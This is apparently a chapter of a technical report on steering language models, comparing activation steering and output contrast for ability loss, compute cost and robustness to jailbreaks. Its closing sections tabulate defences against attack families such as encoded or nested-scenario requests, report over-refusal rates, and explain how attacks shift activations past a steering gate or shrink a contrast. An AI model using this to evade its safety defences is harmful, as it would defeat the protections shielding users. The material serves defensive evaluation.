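They trace such errors to attention. In each attention head, the current token has a vector called a query, $q$, and each token $j$ that it can read from has a vector called a key, $k_j$. The score $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers in each vector, determines how much the head draws on token $j$. Luo and colleagues study a form of steering that adds a vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the query. The score becomes

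$$s_j' = s_j + \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, so only the differences between scores matter, as with logits. Suppose the price of the pizza receives 60% of a head's attention. If steering lowers its score by 2 relative to all the other tokens, its share falls to 17%.

Attention usually concentrates on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, especially at higher strengths. But preventing every shift in attention also removes most of the steering effect, because this kind of steering works by changing attention.

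Their repair, key-orthogonal projection, is more selective:

1. On a set of ordinary tasks, the software records which tokens each head focuses on and which it mostly ignores.
2. It finds the main directions in which the keys of the two groups differ.
3. It removes those directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the focus most.

Steering can then still move attention from one focus token to another. The table shows part of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, has a scale of 1 to 4, and the other scores are percentages:

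| | Corrigibility | Truthfulness | Science questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with projection | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

The projection recovered most of the lost ability with almost no loss of steering. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the other methods degrade the model, though, because Luo and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on behaviour and applied the vectors at every layer. Contrastive Activation Addition scored 25% on the science questions, about what guessing among four options would give. A single-layer vector with a carefully chosen strength should do much better.

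Long inputs made the problem worse. Luo and colleagues steered the same model to put its replies in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in a long text. At 1,000 tokens, the model found the fact over 99% of the time with or without the projection. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with the projection. CareCompanion could lose accuracy in a similar way if it had to find a drug allergy in a long patient record.

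The projection doesn't yet apply to ordinary activation steering. A vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys and the feed-forward blocks at once, so the disturbance to attention is harder to isolate.

### How output contrast damages ability

Output contrast does harm by exaggerating the differences between two sets of predictions, not by directly changing activations or attention. At high strengths, this can promote rare junk tokens like the one in the three-token example.

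A plausibility cut-off removes those tokens, but a less obvious problem remains. With a cut-off of 0.1, a word can be ten times less probable than the best one and still stay in the running. It overtakes the best word if the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts exceeds the best word's ratio by a factor of more than

$$10^{1/\alpha}$$

This factor is 10 at a strength of 1, 3.2 at a strength of 2, and 2.2 at 3. At high strengths, modest differences between the prompts can therefore override a large difference in how well the words fit.

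Dong and colleagues measured the effect on ability by asking models to solve maths problems while playing a student who is good at mathematics. A perfect method would leave accuracy high. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
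| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

Only Llama lost more than 2.5 points at a strength of 1, but every model lost at least 7.5 at a strength of 2. The software always took the highest-scoring token, so these losses can't be due to unlucky sampling.

The contrast may have amplified the persona, and even a good student might make more mistakes than the default assistant. That explanation doesn't fit the IFEval results, where strict accuracy fell for four of the five models at a strength of 2, because the contrast there pushed towards the instructions being tested. Dong and colleagues suggest that steering too strongly disrupts the model's ability to write coherent, well-structured text.

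Small errors matter more in a long answer than in a single-letter one because they have more chance to accumulate. If a maths solution takes 150 tokens, one additional fatal mistake per 600 tokens is enough to lower accuracy from 83.5% to 65.5%.

None of Dong and colleagues' five benchmarks measures repetition or variety of wording. In theory, output contrast should cause fewer loops than a constant vector. Once the reply starts to repeat itself, both runs should predict more repetition, and subtracting one run's predictions from the other's cancels that shared tendency. The contrast could still narrow the vocabulary by favouring words characteristic of the positive prompt. A developer can check for both problems by counting distinct words and repeated phrases at each strength.

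### Tests that miss the damage

A drop in a multiple-choice score is a clear warning, but long written answers can get worse while the score stays stable. As Braun recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points. At large strengths, GPT-4 and human readers judged the writing to be worse. These findings concern different strengths, so they don't show that MMLU would have missed the damage to the writing. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, MMLU was the most sensitive of the three benchmarks.

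*How Far Can You Steer?* chose steering strengths that kept losses small on MMLU and on tests of science and common sense. Some of these settings still damaged abilities that these tests don't measure, and the effect on behaviour carried over unevenly to written answers.

Coherence scores can also be misleading, because a judge that checks only grammar and structure could easily approve an answer that is no use to the person asking. Herbster and colleagues also tested Llama with a system prompt instructing it to insult people. Uniform steering at a strength of 3 raised its non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, with a coherence of 90.5. On ordinary instructions, however, the AlpacaEval judge preferred the steered model's answers only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. For the two token-level methods, the figure stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength. Herbster and colleagues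 added the vector at layer 26 for the coherence score and at layer 29 for AlpacaEval, so the two results don't describe exactly the same intervention.

Automatic checks for repetition can also miss degraded text, so a developer needs to measure variety of vocabulary as well. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered along directions that a separate network had extracted from the activations. Its main detector looked for adjacent repeated words, long runs of one character and very short texts. At one setting, the detector flagged 30.6% of texts, although variety of vocabulary was 95% of the unsteered level. At another, variety fell to 35%, but the detector flagged nothing because the texts repeated whole phrases within grammatical sentences.

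Counts of faults in steered text also need an unsteered baseline. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), models wrote long passages that were supposed to follow a planned arc. A judge found serious faults, such as a drifting story or incoherent language, in 50% of passages without steering, 44% with prompting alone, 58% with adaptive steering and 65% with constant steering. Constant steering therefore accounts for only 15 of the 65 percentage points.

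### Finding the highest usable strength

*How Far Can You Steer?* chose steering strengths under a fixed limit on lost ability. For each of seven behaviours in four models, it chose a layer solely by its effect on the behaviour, then tried strengths from −2 to 2. A strength was acceptable only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three protected tests. It then fixed the acceptable strength with the largest behavioural effect and tested it on new questions.

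The behavioural effects held up well on the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the ability limits were less reliable. When the allowed loss of ability was 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen non-zero settings both kept their behavioural effect and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

Some settings may fail the 1-point limit only because the tests are too small. If steering makes 2.5% of 1,500 answers newly wrong and another 2.5% newly right, the true loss is zero. But the pessimistic end of the interval is typically about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless setting would fail more often than not. Allowing a loss of 3 points is more sensible for tests of this size.

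The same approach can work for CareCompanion with either method:

1. The developer measures the positive prompt alone and sets limits relative to it. These could be a 3-point loss of accuracy, a 5-point loss of coherence and a small increase in the share of replies that loop, break off or reach the length limit.
2. Starting from 0, the developer raises the strength in small steps. At each step, the model writes full-length answers to permitted questions with the product's normal sampling settings, holds some ten-turn conversations, and answers maths and multiple-choice questions.
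3. The developer stops at the first strength that breaks a limit. The step below it is the highest usable strength, but a lower one is preferable if it controls the behaviour just as well.
4. The developer freezes the settings and repeats the tests on new prompts, adding at least one ability that played no part in the search. If the setting fails, a new search needs another fresh set of test prompts.

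For activation steering, it helps to record $\eta$, which is measured against the average activation and is therefore easier to compare between layers than $\alpha$. Steps of 0.1 in $\eta$ would be a reasonable start. The developer should repeat the search at two or three promising layers, since steering at the layer with the strongest behavioural effect may also do the most damage. Each behaviour and direction needs its own strength limit. If the text collapses before the behaviour is strong enough, steering only the early tokens or using a token-level gate may allow a higher strength.

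For output contrast, the developer should fix the plausibility cut-off first, then raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the highest usable $\alpha$ will often be between 1 and 2, and lower for a model like Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that involve calculation. The maths questions should require written working so that small errors can accumulate. If even 0.25 breaks a limit, the developer should try a narrower negative prompt or use the positive prompt alone.

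## What control costs in compute, memory and set-up

Activation steering needs more resources to set up, while output contrast needs more for each token. Which method needs fewer overall depends on how much text the developer serves and how busy the machine is.

### Operations and memory per token

A model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce one token. For Llama-3.1-8B this is about 16 billion operations, and attention to 4,000 earlier tokens adds about 2 billion more.

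Activation steering takes 4,096 additions per layer, one for each coordinate of the activation, or about 131,000 across all 32 layers, if the software multiplies the vector by its strength beforehand. Output contrast repeats the model's whole calculation, which raises the total from 16 billion to 32 billion operations, or about 36 billion with attention included.

Both runs of output contrast use the same copy of the model, about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, but each needs its own key-value cache. Every layer computes a key and a value for each token. Later tokens use the keys to decide which tokens to read from, and the values contain the information they read. The software stores both to avoid recomputing them at every step. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key and the value each consist of 1,024 numbers per layer, so one token takes up

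$$2 \times 1{,}024 \times 32 \text{ layers} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

A 4,000-token conversation needs about 0.5 gigabytes of cache. Output contrast caches two versions of the conversation, so it needs about 1 gigabyte. A steering vector takes up 8 kilobytes, and all conversations can share it.

Extra instructions in the system prompt also add little compute or memory. Adding 100 tokens to a 4,000-token context increases the cache by 2.5% and the operations by about 0.3%. Stanford NLP makes a similar calculation and argues that low overhead alone is a poor reason to prefer steering vectors to prompting. However, it understates the overhead of long prompts. It concludes that 400 extra tokens take up under 0.06% of compute or cache once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, but by its own formula they take up almost 10% of the cache at that length.

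Dong and colleagues suggest that sharing part of the cache could reduce the resources output contrast needs. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so both runs can share the cache up to the first difference between the prompts. If CareCompanion's two prompts share their first 1,000 tokens and differ only in the closing instruction, the two caches together shrink from 1.05 to 0.92 gigabytes. Placing the opposite instructions after the user's question would let the runs share almost everything except the reply, but the model might then treat the instructions as part of the user's message. Sharing the cache doesn't reduce the 32 billion operations for each new token.

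### Idle machines and full ones

Doubling the operations doesn't necessarily double the waiting time. An 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100, a common processor for running language models, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 2 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Producing one token for one user requires reading all 16 gigabytes of parameters, which takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of each step while data is read from memory.

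If the software batches the two runs of output contrast, the processor reads the parameters once for both. The only substantial extra data it reads is the second run's cache, which makes each step about 3% longer. If the software does the runs one after the other, the processor reads the parameters twice and each step takes nearly twice as long.

When the machine is full, however, output contrast halves throughput, the number of tokens per second for all users together. Once the parameters are in memory, the A100 has 64 gigabytes left, enough for 122 ordinary 4,000-token conversations or 61 with output contrast. Either way, each step reads all 80 gigabytes in about 40 milliseconds, but it produces 122 tokens without output contrast and 61 with it. Throughput therefore drops from about 3,000 tokens per second to 1,500. Real software is slower than this, but the ratio should be similar. With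 short conversations, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 150 tokens per step, and output contrast again halves throughput.

### Measured speeds

In practice, activation steering slows a model down more than the operation count suggests. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, added steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They measured its speed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A6000. All their steering vectors consisted of zeros, so the vectors couldn't change the length of the replies. The table gives tokens per second for replies of up to 2,048 tokens:

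| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 58.6 (−14%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
| All 28 layers | 56.8 (−16%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 (−23%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

Steering 28 layers slowed the model only slightly more than steering one. Most of the slowdown therefore seems to come from the code that interrupts the model, since the additions take very little compute. The slowdown was greater for short replies. With three vectors and one request at a time, speed dropped by about a third, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of the overhead as consistently modest.

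The same card produced 111 times as many tokens per second with many requests as with one, so a single request leaves most of its capacity unused. A batched second pass could use some of that capacity. Output contrast might then be no slower than activation steering for a lone user, although combining the logits would add some delay.

Software can affect speed more than the choice of method does. When steering at all layers and generating many long replies, *EasySteer* was 11 times as fast as the steering library pyreft and 22 times as fast as repeng, neither of which runs on vLLM. Steering activations with a slow library could easily give lower throughput than contrasting outputs on a fast server.

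Dang and colleagues timed both kinds of method on Llama-3.1-8B when comparing defences against adversarial prompts. Their method, TERM, uses a single pass. It measures how widely one layer spreads its attention and rescales that layer's update to the residual stream accordingly. On 90 prompts and one A100, TERM produced 45.03 tokens per second, or 94.3% of the speed without a defence (so about 47.8 tokens per second).

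CAST ran at a comparable speed, as did InferAligner, which takes its steering vectors from a safety-trained reference model and uses a gate to control when they are applied. The two output-contrast methods, ROSE and Self-CD, were slower than TERM. Surgical, which removes from the activations a direction linked to unnecessary refusals, was also slower than TERM, even though it doesn't need a second pass.

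Dang and colleagues probably processed one prompt at a time, since their speed was 48 tokens per second and an A100 can produce far more with a full batch. Their ranking is useful for a single user or a lightly loaded machine. On a full server, the gap between the single-pass methods and output contrast should be wider.

### Running the second pass only when needed

The software can skip the second pass without changing the reply when the plausibility cut-off leaves only one token. A cut-off of 0.1 always does this when one token has more than 91% probability. But the software has to run the positive prompt first to find out how many tokens are left, so it can't batch the two runs.

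Skipping saves time, but it avoids operations only for tokens after the last contrast in the reply. When the software next computes the negative prompt's logits, it must also process every token it skipped, because their keys and values are missing from its cache. Processing these tokens together in a single pass is faster than processing them one at a time because the software reads the parameters only once, but it takes the same number of operations.

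Stopping the contrast early therefore saves compute more dependably. Suppose a user's question has 300 tokens and the reply has 200. Contrasting throughout the reply means processing about 500 extra tokens, not counting a stored system prompt. Contrasting only the first 20 tokens of the reply reduces this to about 320. Like steering only the early tokens, this should suit refusals but can't correct a reply that drifts off topic later.

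The software could also skip the second pass when the model is merely fairly confident. Liu and colleagues don't skip anything in LoopCD, but one version reduces the strength when the most probable token is far ahead:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\left[1-(p_1-p_2)\right]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities before the contrast. If they are 95% and 3%, the contrast has only 8% of its full strength, and leaving it out would probably change little.

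On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, this rule raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 61.9% to 73.3%, compared with 70.6% for a fixed strength. On the 2025 problems, the fixed strength scored 58.3% and the rule 56.9%. Weakening the contrast at confident tokens therefore lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points relative to a fixed strength in these tests. However, LoopCD contrasts two stages of one computation, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of contrast. The rule would also leave CareCompanion's most confident off-topic answers unchanged.

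LoopCD also shows that contrast doesn't always increase total compute. Its weaker prediction comes from a state that the model computes anyway, so the method needs at most one extra pass through the output layers. With half the usual number of loops, the contrasted models matched or beat the ordinary ones on average across seven multiple-choice tests, while using 22.5% to 48.2% fewer operations. An ordinary transformer has no loops to cut, so CareCompanion can't offset the compute for a second prompt this way.

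*DIAL* removes the second pass by training a small network to imitate its effect. Training computes the guided probabilities for text the steered model has written, and adjusts the network to bring the steered model's probabilities closer to them. The network takes the instruction, the desired strength, the current activation and 16 recent ones as input, and computes how to change the activation at one layer. On Gemma-2-9B it has 20.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the model, and the steered model keeps 96–99% of its throughput in vLLM.

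One trained network handles new instructions without further training, and training it requires no example answers. The work shifts to set-up, since the training data contained 98,625 instructions. That would be excessive for a single assistant, but a company that serves many assistants from one model could train the network once and use it for all of them.

### Set-up and the break-even point

Suppose a developer tries activation steering at 10 layers and 5 strengths, with 100 test prompts at each setting. The model writes 5,000 replies, or 1 million tokens if each reply has 200. At the 47.8 tokens per second in Dang and colleagues' test, this would take almost six hours. A server that processes many prompts together could probably finish in well under an hour. Building the vector adds little time, because 100 contrast pairs of 100-token prompts contain only 20,000 tokens for the model to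 read.

Output contrast has only its strength and prompts to tune. Testing five strengths on the same 100 prompts produces 500 replies, which cost as much as 1,000 ordinary ones because each requires two runs. On a full machine, the break-even number of served replies, $n$, follows from

$$5{,}000 + n = 1{,}000 + 2n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 4{,}000$$

Activation steering uses less total compute than output contrast after 4,000 replies, or 800,000 tokens. If the developer used output contrast without any tuning, this would take 5,000 replies, or 1 million tokens. A clinic with 1,000 questions a day would reach either number within a week. The reply counts stay the same if question tokens are included, as long as the test questions are about as long as real ones.

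Judging the test replies can take more compute than generating them. If a 70-billion-parameter judge reads 400 tokens for each reply, it performs 17.5 times as many operations as Llama-3.1-8B used to generate the reply. The sweep for activation steering produces 4,500 more replies to judge than the sweep for output contrast. Judging these extra replies moves the break-even point to about 83,000 replies, or nearly three months at the clinic. An automatic check for CareCompanion's fixed apology would take little compute and could replace the judge for much of the search.

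The number of settings tested matters just as much. If the developer tests 15 settings for each method, activation steering takes the compute of 1,500 replies and output contrast takes the equivalent of 3,000, so activation steering uses less compute from the start. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes predicting whether a setting will work before the model has written the full reply, which would shorten the search further. *AUSteer*, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), takes about 15 minutes to analyse the activations and choose where to intervene.

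Frequent changes and idle hardware both favour output contrast. With activation steering, the developer has to repeat the steering search after switching to a new model, and perhaps after each change to the desired behaviour. If the clinic revised CareCompanion's rules every few days, activation steering might never save enough computation to make up for these searches. If the clinic's machine is idle most of the time, output contrast's second pass uses capacity the clinic has already paid for, so activation steering may never make up for its set-up.

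### Support in serving software

*vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) explains that vLLM offers too little access to a model's internal states for activation steering. The paper's plug-in adds that access, and the developer specifies the intervention in a configuration file.

When vLLM serves many users at once, it combines tokens from different requests in a single pass, so steering only some requests requires tracking which tokens belong to each. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, reads where each request's tokens begin and applies a steering vector only to the request that included it. One server can therefore run CareCompanion with steering and other assistants without it. In an example on PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* page, the request specifies the layer, strength and token position.

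Steering is also harder to set up for large models, because the server often splits each layer across several processors. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two common steering libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, don't yet support this splitting. *vLLM-Lens* sends the vectors to the worker process on each processor.

A developer may be able to add a constant vector without a plug-in. The last step in a transformer layer is usually a matrix multiplication whose result the layer adds to the residual stream. If the serving software supports a bias there, meaning a fixed vector added to the result, the developer can store $\alpha v$ as that bias. The model then runs at practically full speed. But the bias affects every token of every request, including the system prompt and the question, and cannot be gated.

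Output contrast needs a server that keeps two runs in step, combines their logits and appends the same token to both. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run models, gained options for a guidance weight and a negative prompt in 2023. Its implementation did the two runs separately and so lost the advantage of batching them.

Dong and colleagues give the lack of robust, standardised tools for activation steering as one reason to prefer output contrast. The vLLM plug-ins weaken that argument. A developer who already uses vLLM may now find activation steering easier to deploy than output contrast, provided the plug-in supports the chosen model.

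### Does guidance match a model twice the size?

A developer willing to double the computation could use a larger model instead of guidance. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two in 2023 on nine standard tests, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. On five tests, they found no statistically significant difference between a model with classifier-free guidance and an unguided model twice its size. The guided model did better on two of the remaining tests and the larger model on the other two. They concluded that a guided model can generally perform as well as one twice as large.

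The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two models perform equally well, especially at the strict 1% threshold that Sanchez and colleagues used. In their own scores, Pythia-1.4B with a guidance weight of 1.5 beat Pythia-2.8B, which is exactly twice its size, on only three of the nine tests.

Averaged over all nine tests, guidance raised the smaller model's score from 53.7% to 56.6%, closing about 70% of the gap to the larger model, which scored 57.7%. But much of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.7%. On the other eight tests, guidance closed less than half of the gap. It didn't help on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the smaller model scored 15.9% with and without guidance and the larger model scored 22.1%.

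These tests mostly required answers of a word or two. On HumanEval, a programming test with longer answers, the best guidance weight raised CodeGen-2B's success rate only from 19.5% to 20.9%.

Dong and colleagues' IFEval results suggest that, for format rules in system prompts, contrast can bring a model close to the performance of one about twice its size. Qwen-2.5-7B with a contrast strength of 1 came within 2 points of Qwen-2.5-14B without contrast, and the 14B model with contrast almost equalled the unmodified 32B model.

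Results were less regular for off-topic questions. On Lei and colleagues' combined score, the default negative prompt lowered the 7B model from 51.8 to 45.4, while the unmodified 14B model scored 54.1. The 14B model with contrast scored 63.8, compared with 50.2 for the unmodified 32B model. But the unmodified 32B model also scored below the unmodified 14B model, so the increase in size from 14B to 32B did not help on this task even without contrast.

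Guidance has an advantage over a larger model when memory is scarce. A model twice the size of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 32 gigabytes for its parameters, while guiding Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16, plus memory for the second cache. On an idle A100, reading the larger model's parameters would take about 16 milliseconds per token, compared with about 8.5 for a guided step with both runs in one batch.

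## How well control holds against adversarial prompts

CareCompanion's developer has to plan for the few users who will try adversarial prompts. Dang and colleagues tested output contrast and activation steering against the same jailbreaks on the same models. They measured whether the models refuse harmful requests, not whether they obey a system prompt, so the results apply to CareCompanion only by analogy.

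### Seven defences against seven kinds of attack

The seven families of attacks included role-play, automatically optimised text, encoded requests, requests in other languages and requests nested inside fictional scenarios. GPT-4o judged whether each reply had blocked the harmful aim. The defence success rate is the average over the seven families, and the over-refusal rate is the average over XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions that sound alarming.

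ROSE and Self-CD are the two output-contrast methods. The five activation defences include CAST, which switches a refusal vector on or off, and AdaSteer, which computes the strength from each prompt. Jailbreak Antidote, another of the five, adds a safety direction but changes only some of the activation's coordinates. Each cell in the table gives the defence success rate, followed by the over-refusal rate, in percent:

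| Defence | Acts on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38 / 6 | 41 / 5 | 30 / 14 |
| ROSE | Outputs | 80 / 10 | 45 / 3 | 51 / 18 |
| Self-CD | Outputs | 55 / 6 | 38 / 4 | 32 / 15 |
| CAST | Activations | 63 / 5 | 42 / 4 | 34 / 18 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Activations | 77 / 9 | 70 / 7 | 42 / 17 |
| Surgical | Activations | 76 / 18 | 40 / 5 | 79 / 9 |
| InferAligner | Activations | 72 / 20 | 66 / 7 | 71 / 26 |
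| AdaSteer | Activations | 92 / 2 | 92 / 9 | 86 / 7 |
| TERM (Dang and colleagues' own) | Activations | 97 / 1 | 98 / 1 | 89 / 7 |

Whether a method changes outputs or activations is a poor predictor of how many attacks it blocks. ROSE did better than four of the five activation defences on Llama, and better than two of the five on each of the other two models. CAST did worse than ROSE on all three models.

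The two methods that adapt their strength to the input, AdaSteer and TERM, did best on all three models. AdaSteer beat the next-best of the seven defences by 12 points on Llama, 22 on Qwen and 7 on Gemma. With about 650 attack prompts, the standard error of each average is under 2 points, so AdaSteer's leads are too large to be chance, but ROSE's 3-point lead over Jailbreak Antidote on Llama could be chance.

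TERM's low over-refusal rate depends on comparing the model's attention during the reply with its attention while reading the prompt. When Dang and colleagues removed that comparison, TERM still blocked 94% of attacks on Llama but refused 78% of the harmless questions.

### Failures that the averages hide

The averages conceal some complete failures. The next table shows the percentage of attacks blocked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order, for three of the families:

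| Defence | Encoded requests | Other languages | Nested scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 14 / 1 | 37 / 3 / 27 |
| ROSE | 51 / 8 / 25 | 61 / 12 / 20 | 85 / 0 / 87 |
| CAST | 0 / 0 / 0 | 46 / 9 / 4 | 56 / 1 / 33 |
| AdaSteer | 82 / 88 / 75 | 100 / 90 / 86 | 86 / 96 / 82 |

CAST blocked no encoded requests on any model, but on Llama it blocked every prompt in one role-play family and one family of optimised text. A gate that detects some kinds of attack and misses others would produce this pattern. InferAligner, which also uses a gate, blocked no encoded requests on Llama or Qwen and 24% on Gemma.

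Qwen blocked fewer attacks with CAST than with no defence in four of the seven families, by 2 to 20 points. A refusal vector shouldn't reduce the number of attacks blocked, so CAST's settings may have been poorly suited to Qwen.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

Dang and colleagues tested their own method, TERM, so its first place calls for caution. That doesn't explain why AdaSteer beat the other existing methods, but the study follows the evaluation in AdaSteer's paper, and AdaSteer is fitted partly to harmful prompts that the model answered. If those prompts resembled the test attacks, AdaSteer had an advantage.

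A separate comparison covered six of the seven families and added AlphaSteer, which learns to steer harmful prompts while leaving harmless ones almost unchanged. AlphaSteer blocked 92% of attacks on Llama and 99% on both Qwen and Gemma, more than AdaSteer blocked in those families. TERM blocked 97% on Llama, 98% on Qwen and 89% on Gemma. However, on Gemma, AlphaSteer refused 21% of the XSTest questions, while TERM refused 5%.

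Shi and colleagues built Self-CD to reduce over-refusal, so its low scores should be read differently. But it had little effect on over-refusal here either, changing the rate by about a point on each model and raising it on two of them. Surgical, which has the same purpose, reduced over-refusal on Gemma but tripled it on Llama.

The study also has no run with a safety prompt alone. ROSE always includes such a prompt on its positive side, so some of its 42-point gain on Llama may come from the prompt rather than the contrast.

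The two output-contrast methods, ROSE and Self-CD, greatly reduced response quality on ordinary instructions. They won only 1% to 3% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the undefended model, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The five activation defences won between 38% and 50%. However, Zhong and colleagues had reported in 2024 that ROSE raised an AlpacaEval score by 6 points.

Sampling could explain the contradiction, because sampling under ROSE's formula doubles the effective temperature, and Zhong and colleagues didn't sample. But badly garbled text should also have raised the over-refusal rate, which counts any failure to give a proper answer. ROSE's rate on Qwen was only 3%. Until someone resolves the contradiction, ROSE's defence scores are hard to trust, whether high or low.

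ROSE's original safety results don't settle how well it holds against adversarial prompts. The tests used 2023 models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and most of the prompts were undisguised harmful questions. ChatGPT judged the answers. The largest gain was about 14 points, but the average gain on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, was only about 1 point.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of defence. Without any defence, Llama-3.2-3B blocked 95% of attacks from the same seven families, more than any of the seven existing defences achieved on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3.5-9B also blocked about 95%. TERM raised each model's rate by only about one percentage point.

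A defence can help overall and still introduce new failures, which a developer who looks only at the net gain would miss. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but it let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked.

### How an attack gets past a steering vector

A jailbreak changes the activations that a harmful request produces. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's position along the refusal direction is above 3. A plain harmful request lies at 4 and a harmless question at 0. One attack moves the harmful request to 1, and a stronger attack moves it to −2.

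A constant push of 2.5 makes the model refuse the weaker attack, which ends up at 3.5, but not the stronger one, which reaches only 0.5. A push of 5.5 makes the model refuse both attacks, but it also raises the harmless question to 5.5, so the model refuses that too. No constant strength handles all three prompts correctly.

A gate could avoid steering on the harmless question, but it has to detect an attack from activations that the attack has already changed. An attack can therefore succeed by moving the activations to the wrong side of the gate's threshold, however strong the steering vector is. AdaSteer uses two measurements to set the steering strength instead of making a single on-off decision, but it can still set the wrong strength if an attack shifts both measurements in an unfamiliar way.

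The harmless prompts used for calibration also affect how good a gate looks. Dang and colleagues checked how well the spread of a model's attention separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation was almost perfect at the best layers when the harmless requests were maths problems, but no better than chance at some layers when they were ordinary instructions. A gate calibrated on maths problems could therefore look excellent and then fail in normal use.

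Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, built a defence, CC-Delta, from the shift in activations that an attack causes. They ran the same harmful request with and without an attack around it and compared the activations on the words the two prompts shared. Both prompts in this contrast pair contain the request, so its topic largely cancels out.

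They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features out of tens of thousands. CC-Delta works as follows:

1. The software measures how much each feature changes between the two versions of the request.
2. It discards features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the attack's template or style.
3. It keeps the features whose changes are statistically consistent, and ranks them by the size of the typical change relative to its variation.
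4. It averages the changes in the top-ranked features and converts the result back into an ordinary steering vector.

The final vector is constant and needs no autoencoder while the model is running. Effective defence usually required tens to hundreds of features.

Assogba and colleagues built the vector from five kinds of attack and tested it on these and others. They compared their method, CC-Delta, with Contrastive Activation Addition on four models, allowing each method the same maximum loss in knowledge, instruction following or fluency. CC-Delta gave the better trade-off on all four, especially against unfamiliar attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary Contrastive Activation Addition made the model far less useful when it had to stop attacks missing from its training pairs.

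Both methods add a constant vector, so most of the difference must come from what the vector contains. Without feature selection and the matching of shared words, CC-Delta blocked attacks only by making the model much less useful, which supports this explanation. The comparison slightly favours CC-Delta, because Assogba and colleagues applied both methods at the layer they had chosen for CC-Delta, and CC-Delta had two settings to tune while Contrastive Activation Addition had one.

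As CC-Delta blocked more attacks, accuracy on IFEval's format instructions fell roughly in proportion, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Many jailbreaks are instructions, so a vector that weakens them may also make the model less likely to follow legitimate instructions, such as CareCompanion's instruction to stay on topic.

### How an attack gets past an output contrast

Output contrast has no gate to deceive, but both of its runs contain the attack, which can shrink the difference between them.

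Let $g$ be the logit of a token that opens a refusal minus the logit of a token that opens an answer. A positive $g$ means that refusal is more likely. After the contrast, the gap is

$$g = g^{+} + \alpha\left(g^{+}-g^{-}\right)$$

If the positive prompt alone fails, $g^{+}$ is negative. As long as $g^{+}$ is greater than $g^{-}$, refusal becomes more likely only when

$$\alpha > \frac{-g^{+}}{g^{+}-g^{-}}$$

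Suppose a plain harmful request gives $g^{+}=-0.5$ and $g^{-}=-3$, so a strength above 0.2 is enough. If an attack changes these values to −4 and −4.5, the strength must exceed 8, which is far above the range in which the text usually stays coherent. A plausibility cut-off of 0.1 would then exclude the refusal token whatever the strength.

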